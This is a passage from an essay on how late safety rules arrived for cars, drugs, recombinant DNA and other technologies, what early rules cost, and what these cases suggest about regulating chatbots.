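The four dates can mislead because driving had become much safer before 1966. Deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966. Total deaths rose over the same period because people drove so much more, and they peaked in 1972. Throughout those decades, a critic could have charted total deaths to cause alarm, while a defender could have charted deaths per mile to reassure.

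A shortage of research into crash injuries explains part of the 53-year lag, and the habit of blaming drivers explains much of the rest. Profits gave car companies a reason to encourage that habit, but no wave of new investment preceded the delay, and investment pressure did not obviously rush anyone. Meta's surprise at how people used its chatbots somewhat resembles the habit of blaming drivers.

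### Medicines and recombinant DNA

In the autumn of 1937, an American company sold a new liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and nobody had tested the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

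Congress took about eight months to pass the 1938 law that required companies to show a new drug was safe before selling it. It could move that quickly because reformers had introduced a bill in 1933 and had been trying to pass it since. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, began using the law to hold back thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Some American doctors handed out trial samples, but the drug never went on general sale in the United States. In 1962 Congress also began to require proof that a drug worked.

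Medicines had long been on sale by 1938, when the United States began requiring new drugs to meet a safety rule before they could be sold. Investors still put enormous sums into the industry, so requiring approval before sale evidently doesn't prevent heavy investment. Chatbots are harder to approve this way because a company may update one every few weeks, while a pill stays the same after its trial.

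Scientists working on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms, paused some experiments before anyone was known to have been harmed. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on precautions that would let most of the work resume. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health began requiring such precautions in laboratories it funded.

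Looking back on the episode in *Meetings that changed the world*, Berg (2008) observed that most of the scientists had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, while many of their successors worked for companies that put commercial considerations first. Of all these cases, this one best supports the critics' causal claim. Genentech, the first well-known company in the field, opened only in 1976, so hardly anyone would have lost a product or a funding round by pausing. But a few hundred specialists who depended on the same funders could also coordinate more easily than rival companies with hundreds of millions of customers, whatever the financial stakes.

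### Which technologies people remember

Histories of late safety rules tend to draw on technologies that became famous because their rules came late, such as steamboats and unsafe cars, which led to disasters, inquiries and books. Few people mention that the American government set radiation limits for microwave ovens in 1971, when fewer than 1% of households owned one.

Late safety rules will seem more common than they are if writers remember them more often than prompt ones. Suppose 100 technologies needed safety rules and 20 got them late (these numbers are invented). If writers remember half of the late cases and one in twenty of the prompt ones, they will recall ten late cases and four prompt ones. Late cases would then make up 71% of their examples but only 20% of all cases. Most of the six cases in the table were included because people already argue about them, so the table has the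 same bias and can show how a delay happened but not how common delays are.

The same problem affects the claim about investment. To test it, historians would need a list of technologies chosen without regard to their safety record, some with heavy investment and some without. Aviation would complicate any simple result, because American aircraft makers and early airlines lobbied for the federal safety law of 1926. Frightened passengers and costly insurance were holding back their business.

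Self-driving cars are a more recent exception. First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots* argues that regulators watched Waymo's cars closely for years because everyone understood what a car could do to a pedestrian, while the dangers of ChatGPT were unfamiliar in 2022. Both technologies attracted billions of dollars. If the essay is right, how easily people can picture an injury is a better predictor of caution than the amount of investment.

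### What early rules can cost

The disasters a safety rule prevents are hard to count, and so are the useful products it keeps off the market. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate the loss from missing products. He found that the number of new American drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost more from missing medicines than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Drug innovation also declined in Britain, though less steeply, so the law probably explains only part of the American decline.

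Peltzman was equally doubtful about car safety rules, arguing in 1975 that drivers who felt safer took more risks, so additional pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars. Later evidence has mostly contradicted him. The federal road-safety agency estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012. The agency has an interest in a high figure, and much of the total comes from seat belts, which work only when people wear them. But the estimate would have to be enormously wrong for there to have been no benefit.

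Section 230 gives opponents of early regulation their best example from the internet. They argue that if forums could have been sued over every user's post, small companies could never have hosted public discussion, and people would have lost far more than they gained. But the law also delayed a remedy for design faults that had little to do with users' posts. Narrower immunity from lawsuits might have kept most of the benefit, though features such as infinite scroll did not exist when Congress wrote the law in 1996.

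Parliament wrote Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 for heavy steam engines on roads, about twenty years before Karl Benz built his car. The act limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The flag requirement ended in 1878, but light motor cars did not get a workable speed limit until 1896. Historians disagree about how far the law held back British car makers.

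The rules for recombinant DNA did much less lasting damage. As experiments failed to produce the feared organisms, the National Institutes of Health began relaxing its guidelines within about three years, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most of the work. It could do this without a new law from Congress. By contrast, the limits on children's use in California's Adam's Law are part of the statute, so legislators will probably have to amend it if one hour at a time proves to be the wrong limit.
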